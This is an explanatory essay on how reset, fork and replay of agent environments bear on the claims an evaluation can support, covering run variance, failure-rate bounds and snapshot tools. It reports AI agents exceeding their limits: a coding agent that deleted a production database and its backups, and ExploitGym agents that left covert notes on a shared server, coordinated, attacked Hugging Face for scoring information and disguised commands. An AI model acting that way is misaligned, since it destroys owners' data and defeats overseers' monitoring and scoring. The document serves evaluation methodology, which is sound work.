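# What resettable and replayable environments let agent evaluations prove

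## What reset, fork and replay are, and which claims depend on them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps, together with the program that runs it. Companies use agents to write software, handle refunds and look after servers. To find out how an agent behaves, an evaluator gives it a task, lets it act and checks what it did. The agent's environment is everything it acts on or observes during the task, such as files, programs, databases, websites and people.

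Evaluators can save some environments, such as virtual computers, copy them and restart them from the saved copy as often as they like. They can't do that with the public web or with a customer in a chat. An environment that evaluators can neither save nor restore is a live environment, and a test in a live environment supports fewer conclusions than the same test in one they can restore.

### The agent loop, and why runs differ

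An agent works in a loop, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write as

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S includes all the facts about the environment and the agent's context that can affect what happens next, such as the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools and the files on disk. The program assembles a text from part of the state, and the model reads it and produces an output Y. The program turns that output into an action A, such as a shell command. The environment returns an observation O, such as the command's printed result, and the next round starts from the new state S′.

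A run is one complete sequence of actions and observations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and separates the transcript (the record of everything the agent wrote and received) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). The two can differ, as when an agent finishes by writing that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

An agent given the same task twice will usually produce two different runs. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it normally draws the next token at random from those probabilities. One different token can lead to a different command, which returns a different observation and changes the rest of the run.

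Setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero makes the program take the most probable token every time, but runs still vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten repetitions, and the spread persisted at temperature zero. In one pair of zero-temperature runs, the model produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Part of the cause is that arithmetic rounding on the model's servers varies with the hardware and with how the server groups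 requests.

Scores on individual tasks can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business web software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. The standard deviation within a pairing was typically 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. With three runs of each, the weaker of two pairings scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time.

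Controlling the model's randomness would not be enough. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, cannot stop a web page or a database row from changing. An evaluator who removed every source of variation would get the same run each time, which helps with debugging but does not show how often the agent fails.

### Reset, fork, replay and resampling

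Suppose a company's server has almost run out of disk space, and an administrator tells an agent to free some. The largest item on the disk is the company's only backup of its customer database, a 400-gigabyte copy in a directory named `old`. The agent may delete temporary files and logs, as the administrator wanted, or it may delete the backup.

Something close to this happened in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss among the results.

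To test the agent safely, the evaluator builds a copy of the server and takes a snapshot, which saves the copy's state at one moment. The snapshot boundary separates the state that the snapshot captures from the state it leaves out. Here, the boundary includes the server's disk and memory but not a storage account with a cloud provider.

A reset returns the environment to a snapshot, usually the one from the start of the task. After a run in which the agent deleted the backup, the evaluator resets the server, the backup is there again, and a new run can begin. (A reset can also fail unnoticed, if something outside the boundary changed.)

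The evaluator can also take snapshots in the middle of a run. Suppose the agent lists the largest directories in its eighth action and deletes the backup in its ninth. From a snapshot taken between the two, the evaluator can fork the run, which means starting several separate continuations, each on its own copy of the server. The evaluator has to restore the agent's context along with the disk, because an agent that remembers deleting the backup is not in the state it was in before. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system for saving and restoring agents' environments. Its rollback operation deliberately leaves the context unchanged so that the agent remembers its failed attempts. This suits an agent recovering from a mistake, but in an evaluation the continuations would not start from the state in the snapshot, which would make the comparison invalid. The testing method in *Efficient Agent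 Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) therefore saves the complete execution state, including tools and memory, just before each reply from a simulated user, and branches from there.

Resampling means restoring a past moment and letting the model choose again. If the evaluator resamples the ninth action 200 times and the agent deletes the backup 14 times, the probability of deletion from that moment is about 7%. The evaluator can also change something before continuing, such as the directory's name from `old` to `backup`. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) calls this a counterfactual fork, which starts from a frozen state and changes one declared factor.

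Replay, which people often confuse with reset and fork, reruns a past run with its recorded inputs so that it unfolds as before. Those inputs include the model's recorded outputs, so the model makes no new choices. If the bad run is replayed a thousand times, the backup is deleted every time. An investigator can stop the replay before the ninth action and examine the disk, but can't use the repetitions to estimate how often the agent would delete the backup again.

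*Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, 2026) distinguishes seven meanings of "replay", including an identical log file, an identical sequence of actions, an equivalent final decision, code that reruns on recorded results without live calls, and an outside world that matches the log. A system can satisfy one of these without satisfying another. Nakajima checked 317,296 possible cutting points in 5,540 agent logs. The log was enough to rebuild the recorded state at every point, but at 36,251 of them the cut fell in the middle of a request to the model, and the log did not justify continuing the run from there.

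Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo anything outside it. If the agent emailed the administrator before deleting the backup, the administrator still has the email, even though the restored server has no trace of it. Card payments and deletions on someone else's machine aren't undone either.

### Four levels of access

How much an evaluator can reset, fork or replay depends on the environment. A single pass through a live environment allows the least. When the agent cleans up a real server, whatever it deletes stays deleted, and the next run starts with the disk in a different state.

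At the next level, the evaluator can reset only to the start, which allows any number of complete runs from the same beginning. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this by giving each run its own container (an isolated software environment), with nothing carried over to the next.

Being able to fork from any state that some run has already visited is even more useful. An evaluator who can only reset to the start may still be able to reach such a state by resetting and then replaying the recorded actions that led to it. This works as long as the environment responds identically each time.

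The value of the extra access has a precise form in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learner that only ever sees whole runs from the start with one that may also return to any state it has met before. Take a learner with a guess about how much reward will follow an action. To check the guess it needs the average over everything that might happen next. A single run supplies one next state, so the squared error of the guess gets mixed up with the luck of that one draw:

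expected squared gap = (error of the guess)² + variance of what happens next

A learner that can reset to an earlier state can take the same action from it K times and average the results to reduce the effect of chance. Mhammedi and colleagues prove that this permits efficient learning in a class of problems where known methods without resets need much stronger assumptions. Their theorems concern learning a policy rather than measuring one, but an evaluator also has to separate regular behavior from chance. If one transcript shows a deletion after a directory listing, the evaluator needs many continuations from the listing to estimate how often the deletion follows.

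The widest access lets the evaluator start from a state that no run produced, such as a disk laid out by hand with an invented conversation leading up to the decision. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach a dangerous situation, but the risk is that the agent would never reach the constructed one in a real run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who removes an agent's error from its history but leaves the damage in the environment. No real run would contain that combination, and the agent's behaviour there may be a reaction to the inconsistency.

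### Five kinds of claim

An evaluation report may claim that a behaviour can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, that its rate is below some bound, that a particular detail causes it, or that the evaluator has examined every behaviour up to some limit. These claims require different kinds of access to the environment.

| Claim | In the server example | Least access that supports it |
|---|---|---|
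| The behaviour can happen | The agent deletes the only backup in some run | A single pass through a live environment |
| It happens at a given rate | The agent deletes the backup in about 4% of runs | Reset to the start, many runs |
| It is rarer than a bound | The agent deletes the backup in fewer than 0.1% of runs | Reset to the start, about 3,000 runs without a deletion |
| A given detail causes it | The agent deletes the backup because the directory has the name `old` | Reset to the start, if the detail is present there and the evaluator can change it; otherwise a fork with one edit |
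| All behaviours up to some limit have been examined | No sequence of up to five commands from a fixed list deletes the backup | Fork from any visited state |

One deletion, such as the one at PocketOS, is enough to prove that an agent can delete data. But a single clean run is very weak evidence that it won't, because an agent that deletes the backup in 4% of runs will pass a single test 96% of the time.

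Evaluators can also estimate a rate from live use if enough users give the agent similar jobs. That rate is an average over whatever servers and instructions those users had, and the evaluator cannot return to any of them to see what made the difference. Small failure rates matter because repeated runs make at least one failure more likely. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes a backup in 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand clean-ups.

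People overreach most often when they make causal claims. An agent that deletes a backup directory named `old` may write "this directory is old, so it is safe to remove" in its transcript, but it might have deleted the directory under any other name. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want the evaluator to restore the moment, change only the detail in question and let the agent continue. One changed continuation is not enough, because two continuations from an identical state can differ by chance. The evaluator needs, say, 200 with the name `old` and 200 with `backup`. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* adds that a fork alone does not identify a cause, and that the study must also declare its repeats, its controls and anything else that might have changed along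 with the name.

Examining every behaviour up to a limit requires forks, because the evaluation must visit each point where the agent could have acted differently and follow the alternatives. The possible continuations multiply at every step, so such a claim depends heavily on where the limit is set.

### The bound from seeing no failures

Suppose the evaluator runs the clean-up task n times from the same snapshot and the agent never deletes the backup. The rate need not be zero. If the agent deletes the backup with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

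p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. With 3,000 clean runs the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 95% confidence attached to it means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a test of this size would come out clean at most one time in twenty. A single deletion among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates failure-rate bounds for tests that try to provoke harmful output from models. No failures in 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass that test 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of such a false pass to below 5% takes about 2,995 trials if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as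 many runs, so evaluators may be tempted to save effort by starting many runs from a few promising snapshots.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Three thousand continuations of one snapshot from the middle of a run bound the failure rate from that moment, but not the rate from the start of the task. Spreading them over thirty snapshots, a hundred each, helps less than it seems to, because continuations of the same snapshot tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses the standard correction for clustered data, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 continuations are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough approximation, but it is certain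 that the correlation loosens the bound. Kaur also counts a hundred attempts as one trial if the tester adapts each attempt to the one before.

The formula also assumes that the agent and the environment are the same in every run, an assumption that fails easily. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous settings for the test machines' memory and processing power, with the model, the agent program and the tasks held fixed. The engineers also had the impression that results shifted with the time of day, but they did not measure this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that a provider can also change a hosted model at any time. Three thousand runs over a fortnight may therefore test two slightly different agents, even if the server is reset before each run.

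### What no reset supplies

Even if both assumptions hold perfectly, the evaluator knows only that this agent, with this instruction, on this server, deletes the backup in fewer than 0.1% of runs. That doesn't establish how often the agent would delete it if the backup were in a directory named `tmp2`, or if the administrator wrote "be aggressive". More runs from the same snapshot would tighten the bound, but it would still apply only to this instruction and server. To generalize, the evaluator needs more tasks and servers, and a reason to think they resemble the ones the agent will encounter in use.

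Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on cases from a test distribution bounds the failure rate on that distribution, but not in deployment unless a further assumption links the two. All the failures could be in cases that the test almost never samples but users encounter constantly.

More control can also mean less realism. In the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, a group of government AI institutes tested agents on fraud and data leakage with tools that only simulated their effects. In some of the original tests, a language model simulated the tools. Its answers varied from run to run, so the institutes wrote the simulated tools by hand instead. This gave them consistency and avoided accidental harm, but lost some fidelity, meaning how closely a simulated tool's responses match those of the real one.

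The PocketOS incident shows how a snapshot can miss damage caused by a system outside its boundary. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and the cloud provider's interface then wiped the backups. An evaluator who had copied the company's server faithfully but left that interface outside the snapshot could have watched the agent delete the database in every run and found the backups intact each time.

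## Taking a snapshot and checking that the reset is complete

A reset can restore only what the evaluator chose to save in the snapshot, and many tools save only the disk. Suppose that before the snapshot, the agent had moved into `/data` and started a program that compresses old logs in the background. If the evaluator restores only the disk, the agent's terminal opens in its default directory, where `rm -r old` would no longer target `/data/old`, and the compression program is no longer running.

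| State to save | On the server | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The backup, the logs, installed packages | The next run starts with the backup already gone |
| Process memory | The log-compression program, halfway through | The program disappears, or keeps running and writes to the restored disk |
| Databases | Customer records | Rows that the agent changed stay changed |
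| Terminal session | Current directory, variables | `rm -r old` acts on a different directory |
| Clock | The date the agent uses to judge a backup's age | A day-old backup looks three weeks old |
| Random seeds | The generator that names temporary files | Forks with identical actions diverge |
| Open connections | A login to the storage account | The first command after the restore fails |
| The agent's context | The directory listing it has just read | The agent remembers a deletion that hasn't happened |

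Some parts of an environment are harder to save than others. A database server holds recent changes in memory and writes them to disk in batches, so the evaluator has to save its memory and files at the same instant or use the database's own export. With an open connection, the evaluator controls only one end. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the remote computer keeps its own count of the data exchanged and record of the login, so the two ends no longer match after a restore.

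The terminal also complicates restoring a snapshot. *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, reports that the lab's engineers, who build systems for saving and branching agents' environments, underestimated this problem at first. An interactive shell depends on a terminal device, and both have to survive the restore. Most mainstream sandboxes (isolated environments for running an agent's commands) open a new terminal for every command, so there is no session to save, but a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command.

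The evaluator has to decide how a reset should treat the clock and the random seeds. Restoring the clock to the old time can make outside services refuse a login, while setting it to the present makes the files look older in each successive run. If the snapshot includes the random number generator's state, every fork gets the same sequence of numbers, which helps when the forks are supposed to match. But if the task runs its tests in random order, 200 forks will all run them in the same order, and the resulting failure rate applies only to that order.

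### Why half a restore is worse than none

The evaluator has to restore files and memory together, because a running program holds open files, cached copies of their contents and assumptions about which packages are on the disk. Restoring only the files leaves the program with cached contents that no longer match the disk, and restoring only the memory resumes the program with files that have changed since the snapshot. In both cases the agent continues from a state that never occurred in any run.

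*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example of an incomplete reset with Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves project files before it edits them. The agent removed malicious code from a repository and ran a security scan, which passed. After the agent hit an error, the user rolled the files back to the last saved version, which still contained the malicious code. The passing scan was still in the agent's records, so the agent did not scan again and released the malicious version as verified. No one had tampered with the saved files or the scan.

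The paper calls a saved state causally consistent if, for every event it reflects, it also reflects the earlier events that led to it. The restored state here is not causally consistent, because it includes the passing scan but not the clean-up that made the scan pass. An evaluator scoring this run would conclude that the agent had carelessly released malware, even though the restore had put the agent in a position that no continuous run could reach.

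Some tools permit such mismatches by design. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a text editor, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes leaves files over 10 megabytes out of its snapshots, so they would omit the 400-gigabyte backup in the clean-up test.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tasks still succeed after a partial restore. They took 50 tasks that an agent had already completed from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. They interrupted each run once at a random point, restored part of the state and continued. In one version of the experiment, which continued the runs with the model's recorded replies, 6% of the tasks still succeeded when only the conversation was restored, and 48% succeeded when the conversation and files were restored but process memory was not. Restarting from the beginning always worked, but increased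 the median time by a factor of 1.81.

In the other version, a live model continued the run, and the figures were 28% and 34%. The live agent sometimes noticed that something was missing and rebuilt it, which explains how conversation-only restores could succeed more often than with recorded replies. When the files were restored too, the agent's corrections often took the run further off course. The agent's repairs are a problem for evaluation because they become part of the behavior under test. An evaluator might see an agent reinstall a package, restart a service and delete a stale lock file, and assume that all of this was work on the task.

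How much state matters depends on how the evaluator scores the task. Terminal-Bench checks the whole sandbox at the end, including running services. SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, mainly checks the final patch. Losing a background process in SWE-bench often doesn't affect the score, though it could still change what the agent did while working on the task.

### What each method saves and costs

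Git, a version-control system, can restore a project's files but not installed packages or system settings elsewhere on the disk. "Committing" a container saves its whole file system but loses running services, background jobs and the terminal session. With copy-on-write storage, a snapshot copies almost nothing because the old data stays in place and only the changes are written somewhere new.

Saving memory requires a different tool, such as CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), which writes a running Linux process to disk and can restart it later. CRIU saves the process's memory and its list of open files, but not the contents of those files. A snapshot of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, can include nearly everything, although some virtual-machine software saves the memory and leaves the disk to a separate tool.

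*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the times below, except those for CRIU, which Xu and colleagues measured. The last three rows are averages from one set of code-repair runs. The other rows are typical ranges or come from different machines, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Files | Memory | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | One project | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
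| Container commit and restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write disk snapshot | Yes | No | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| CRIU | No | Yes | 0.06 s for an almost empty process, 1.4 s for 2 GB (save and restore together) | (included) |
| Firecracker virtual-machine snapshot | Separately | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | Yes | Yes | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (virtual machine) | Yes | Yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
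| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Saving process memory takes most of the time in a snapshot. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that a copy-on-write file snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, even when many sandboxes shared a machine. When 64 sandboxes each saved one gigabyte of memory at the same time, the saves took 47 seconds. Snapshots of ordinary cloud machines are slower still because they are meant for backup. Xu and colleagues needed 353 seconds to save and restore a machine on Amazon's cloud.

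Resetting to the start and repeating the recorded actions avoids saving memory, but Dong and colleagues found that each restore took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and the rest went to restarting the agent, reloading its indexes and repeating the actions. Restores also take longer with every action the agent has taken.

DAPLab compared several snapshot methods on Terminal-Bench, using a search procedure that tries an action, scores the result and returns to promising states. The baseline was the best of 20 agent runs from the start, which solved under 30% of the tasks in more than two hours. The search did about as well as the baseline when it used container snapshots that saved only files. It did worse with a combination that saved files and memory but lost the terminal session. DAPLab's own system, Waypoint, uses copy-on-write file layers and CRIU, and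 also saves the terminal session. With Waypoint, the search matched the baseline in under ten minutes and then exceeded it.

The comparison doesn't separate completeness from speed, because the combined method was also slow. DAPLab was also testing its own product. The companion tool StateFork may be more useful to an evaluator, because its save and restore commands are the same for Docker, CRIU, virtual machines and Waypoint. An evaluator can run the same test with two snapshot methods and see whether the agent's failure rate depends on the method.

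### How DeltaBox saves and restores a state

The design of DeltaBox follows from a measurement. In the code-repair runs that Dong and colleagues studied, only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data changed from one step to the next. DeltaBox therefore records the changes instead of copying everything. It saves a state as follows:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply. No command is running and no file is half-written.
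2. The agent's process clones itself. The clone shares the original's memory until one of them changes something, so making it takes only milliseconds. DeltaBox freezes the clone and keeps it as a template.
3. The file system makes its current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer and leave the old one intact.
4. CRIU writes the template's memory to disk in the background, as a second copy.
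5. DeltaBox registers the file layers and the process together as one snapshot. If the machine crashes before this step, no half-finished snapshot is available to restore.

To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox stops the current agent, switches the file system back to the saved layers and clones the template. The new process waits for the file switch to finish, then continues from the instruction after the save. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, it rebuilds the process from CRIU's copy, which takes 9.29 milliseconds instead of 1.86.

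Two mechanisms keep the halves of the state consistent. Programs often hold files open while the layers change, so DeltaBox labels each open file with the number of the layer arrangement it came from. If that number is out of date, DeltaBox looks the file up again. The agent's connection to the model provider would not survive cloning, so a separate process holds it.

DeltaBox saves a state in 10.83 milliseconds, entirely while the agent is waiting for the model. E2B, a provider of cloud sandboxes, and CubeSandbox both have to pause a whole virtual machine to save it. After a restore, they spend more than half the time waiting for the agent inside the machine to respond. In a search that saved or restored at nearly every step, saving and restoring took 41.5% of E2B's total running time, 46.3% of CubeSandbox's, and 1 to 2% of DeltaBox's. DeltaBox can start up to 64 copies from one state, taking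 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds for each.

DeltaBox is fast partly because its snapshots cover less than the whole machine. It runs many branches inside a single virtual machine, where they share the operating-system kernel and any files outside the project directory that DeltaBox manages. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo changes to those files. This may be fine for a code-repair task, but in the clean-up test the agent might delete files anywhere on the disk, so the evaluator would have to have DeltaBox manage the whole disk or save the entire machine.

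Restore speed matters more in some evaluations than in others. Suppose the evaluator wants 200 continuations of ten steps each, all from the moment before the agent deletes the backup. At the median of 3.34 seconds per step that Wu, Chang and colleagues recorded, the continuations take about 6,700 seconds to run. The 200 restores would add about 85 seconds on E2B and less than half a second on DeltaBox. E2B is fast enough here, and its wider boundary matters more than the time saved. DeltaBox's speed becomes important when the evaluator takes a snapshot after every action and returns to many of those snapshots.

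### Saving less often, and saving without special permissions

Crab reduces snapshot overhead by skipping unnecessary saves. A monitor in the operating system tracks which files, processes and memory pages each step changes, ignoring temporary files that no longer exist. More than 75% of steps leave no changes that a later restore would need. For the rest, Crab saves the files, the processes or both. If it saves only one, it pairs that with the latest valid version of the other. For example, if step 1 changes only files, its snapshot combines the files from step 1 with the processes from step 0.

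In Crab's main tests, on tasks where Terminal-Bench's checks cover the full sandbox, restoring only the conversation gave correct results 8 to 13% of the time, and restoring the files as well raised this to 28 to 42%. Crab gave correct results every time. Even with one crash per task, its running time was within 1.9% of that of an uninterrupted run without snapshots. Saving everything after every step was equally correct but took up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

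When the agent program runs inside the sandbox, its memory changes at every step, so Crab doesn't save a snapshot for those changes alone. After a restore, the agent may therefore be one step behind the files. Suppose step 2 writes "a" to a file and step 3 adds "b". An agent that returns to the end of step 2 while the file already contains "ab" would add another "b". Crab prevents this by answering the agent's repeated requests with the stored replies and skipping the actions until the agent has caught up. An evaluator should count those steps as replay, because the model makes no new choices in them.

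DeltaBox needs a special module in the operating-system kernel, which an evaluator on a shared university or company cluster may not be allowed to install. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the agent on a simulated kernel that is an ordinary program. This program keeps all the information about the container's processes, files and connections in its own memory, so it can clone the whole container without administrator rights. Connections between programs in the container survive the cloning.

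Guo and colleagues tested this on chip-design software that keeps many gigabytes in memory. Cloning a session took 1.03 seconds instead of 86.5, and several copies together used 31 to 72% less memory because they shared the parts that hadn't changed. DeltaBox clones much faster, but these sessions were far larger, and this method also works on ordinary Macs and Windows computers.

### Payments, messages and used-up credentials

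All these methods restore only what is inside the machine. If the agent emails the administrator in its tenth action and the evaluator runs 200 continuations from a snapshot taken after the ninth, the administrator may get 200 emails. The restored agent also has no record of the earlier emails, so it can repeat an action that it would never repeat in an uninterrupted run.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with payments in *ACRFence*. Their agent, the program Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, had to transfer money through a simulated bank. Like real payment services, the bank used reference numbers to recognize accidental repeats. After the first payment went through, the researchers restored the agent to a point just before it. The agent then generated a new reference number, and the bank accepted a second payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and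 in none of the 10 without one.

Ten out of ten is a small sample, from one model and one kind of task. Still, if the true chance of a duplicate were below 74%, ten in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so duplicates were common in this set-up. They occur partly because protections against repeated payments assume the program will resend exactly the same request, which a model usually doesn't do.

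In a second experiment, a manager gave the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent did so. After a restore, the agent held the approval again with no memory of having used it, and could apply it to a different customer. Both attempts succeeded when the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose a program that logs each irreversible action and compares new requests with the log, but they have not yet built it.

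The software that manages agents can cause work to be repeated even without a model's variability. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks with fixed scripts and no language model. LangGraph saves an agent's progress after each stage, but when Khan killed the process and resumed it, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed work after restoring a saved state, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed at once from the same pending human approval, the approved action usually ran once per process.

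Outside state can also change what a repeated action does. In another demonstration by Wu, Li and colleagues, an agent was testing a mail-forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox. It then selected a real mailbox to inspect it, and an error led the user to restore the earlier task history. This returned the agent to the point of creating the test rule, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the rule was applied to that mailbox and forwarded real messages.

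*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out which restores are safe using the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to supplier R. Next, the agent restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L in a separate branch, intending to merge that branch's work into the current run. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so an agent relying on it alone might ask for approval again or pay L as well.

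The rules allow two complete sequences:

reserve → approve → pay L → ship

reserve → approve → pay R → ship

Before the agent has paid, it may fork to compare the suppliers, because both sequences are still possible. Once it has authorized payment to R, no permitted sequence includes paying L, and restoring the workspace can't change that. The checking program lists every sequence that could still finish the task within the rules, then removes any that could make a required result unreachable. If none remain, it rejects the operation and gives a proof. Otherwise, the agent may follow only the remaining sequences.

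To do this, the checker needs a record that the agent cannot edit and that restores do not roll back. The record must include the structure of the task and its required results, the earlier authorizations and the progress of each call, and the rules for any call under way during the restore. It must also show which calls refer to the same real action. Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that without this last item, identical records can require opposite answers, because "approve purchase 42" may be a new request or a repeat of the old one. They checked the core results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The guarantee holds only if every tool call goes through the checker.

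An evaluator, unlike a company with a live agent, can run a simulated bank, mail server or approval service inside the snapshot boundary, so a reset restores its accounts along with everything else. If the agent has to use a real service, the evaluator needs an outside log of what the agent sent and should not take snapshots shortly before an irreversible action. Otherwise each fork changes the conditions for later forks, for instance by lowering the account balance.

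### The notes that outlasted their sandboxes

A shared service can also connect runs that the evaluator believes are separate. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes all used the same package server inside OpenAI.

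According to OpenAI's technical report, the first messages date from training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that couldn't obtain a file left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes, and they began leaving their own. Each sandbox disappeared when its run ended, but the server kept the notes.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice. On June 27 they traced a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The server failed under the load on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared login and resumed the security tests on July 7. By the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

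METR, an organization that tests AI models, covers the days that followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for information about how the tasks were scored. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it disclosed the incident the next day.

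These runs were no longer separate trials. About ten hours after one agent had set up the main message board, a new agent with the same task arrived and received a file of the first agent's research, so the second attempt started with the results of the first. More agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it.

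This undermines any rate calculated from the runs. If one agent posts a solution and a hundred others use it, the hundred successes reflect only one discovery. Similarly, 700 agents did not each decide independently to attack a company. The correction for clustered trials that Kaur uses treats 1,200 runs with a correlation of 0.1 as equivalent to about ten independent runs. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since no one has measured the real correlation, and the correction doesn't account for later agents knowing more than earlier ones.

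The hard tasks were the most affected. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Dropping only the runs that used the board would therefore leave an easier set of tasks and bias the results in a different way.

Runs were also connected through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Resetting the server couldn't have changed these. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while agents could already exchange notes, and had rewarded some runs that used unintended tools. Every new run started with weights that reflected what the model had learned from those runs.

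OpenAI later removed the package server from these sandboxes, initially blocked all their outgoing connections, and required each sandbox to run in its own small virtual machine. The virtual machines alone would not have been enough, because the agents had left the notes on a server they were allowed to use.

### Tests of a reset

An evaluator can check most of this before the first real run. The simplest test compares the state before and after a reset. The evaluator first takes an inventory, recording a hash of every file, the permissions, the running processes, the contents of each database and the shell variables. A script then does as much damage as the agent might. On the server, it deletes the backup, installs a package, edits a customer record and leaves a program running in the background. After the reset, the evaluator takes the inventory again and compares the two. Some differences,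 such as new process numbers, are harmless, but it is best to list these in advance.

The inventory should be taken from outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights can change the tools inside it. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, although OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

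An inventory can miss something in memory, so the evaluator should also check that work continues properly after a restore. The interruption experiment in *Crab* is a good model. It stops a successful run at a random point, restores it, plays back the remaining recorded actions and applies the task's usual scoring. Using recorded actions is important because a live agent may repair a broken environment and hide the fault, as it did in some of the runs where only the conversation was restored. Files that a program holds open need a separate test. The 61 checks that Dong and colleagues ran on DeltaBox's file system include the case where a program has deleted a file but still has it open.

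The next test is to fork twice from the same snapshot and run an identical script in both copies. If the outputs differ, the snapshot is missing something that matters, usually the clock, a random seed or an outside service. The evaluator should then change a file in one copy and check whether the change appears in the other, especially if the two share a machine.

Evaluators also need to check that forks differ when they should. Khan found that when a script returned to the same approval request and gave a different answer, LangGraph saved the second answer but never used it. An evaluator who forked at that point to compare "yes" with "no" would have seen the same behavior in both branches and might have concluded that the agent ignores people's decisions.

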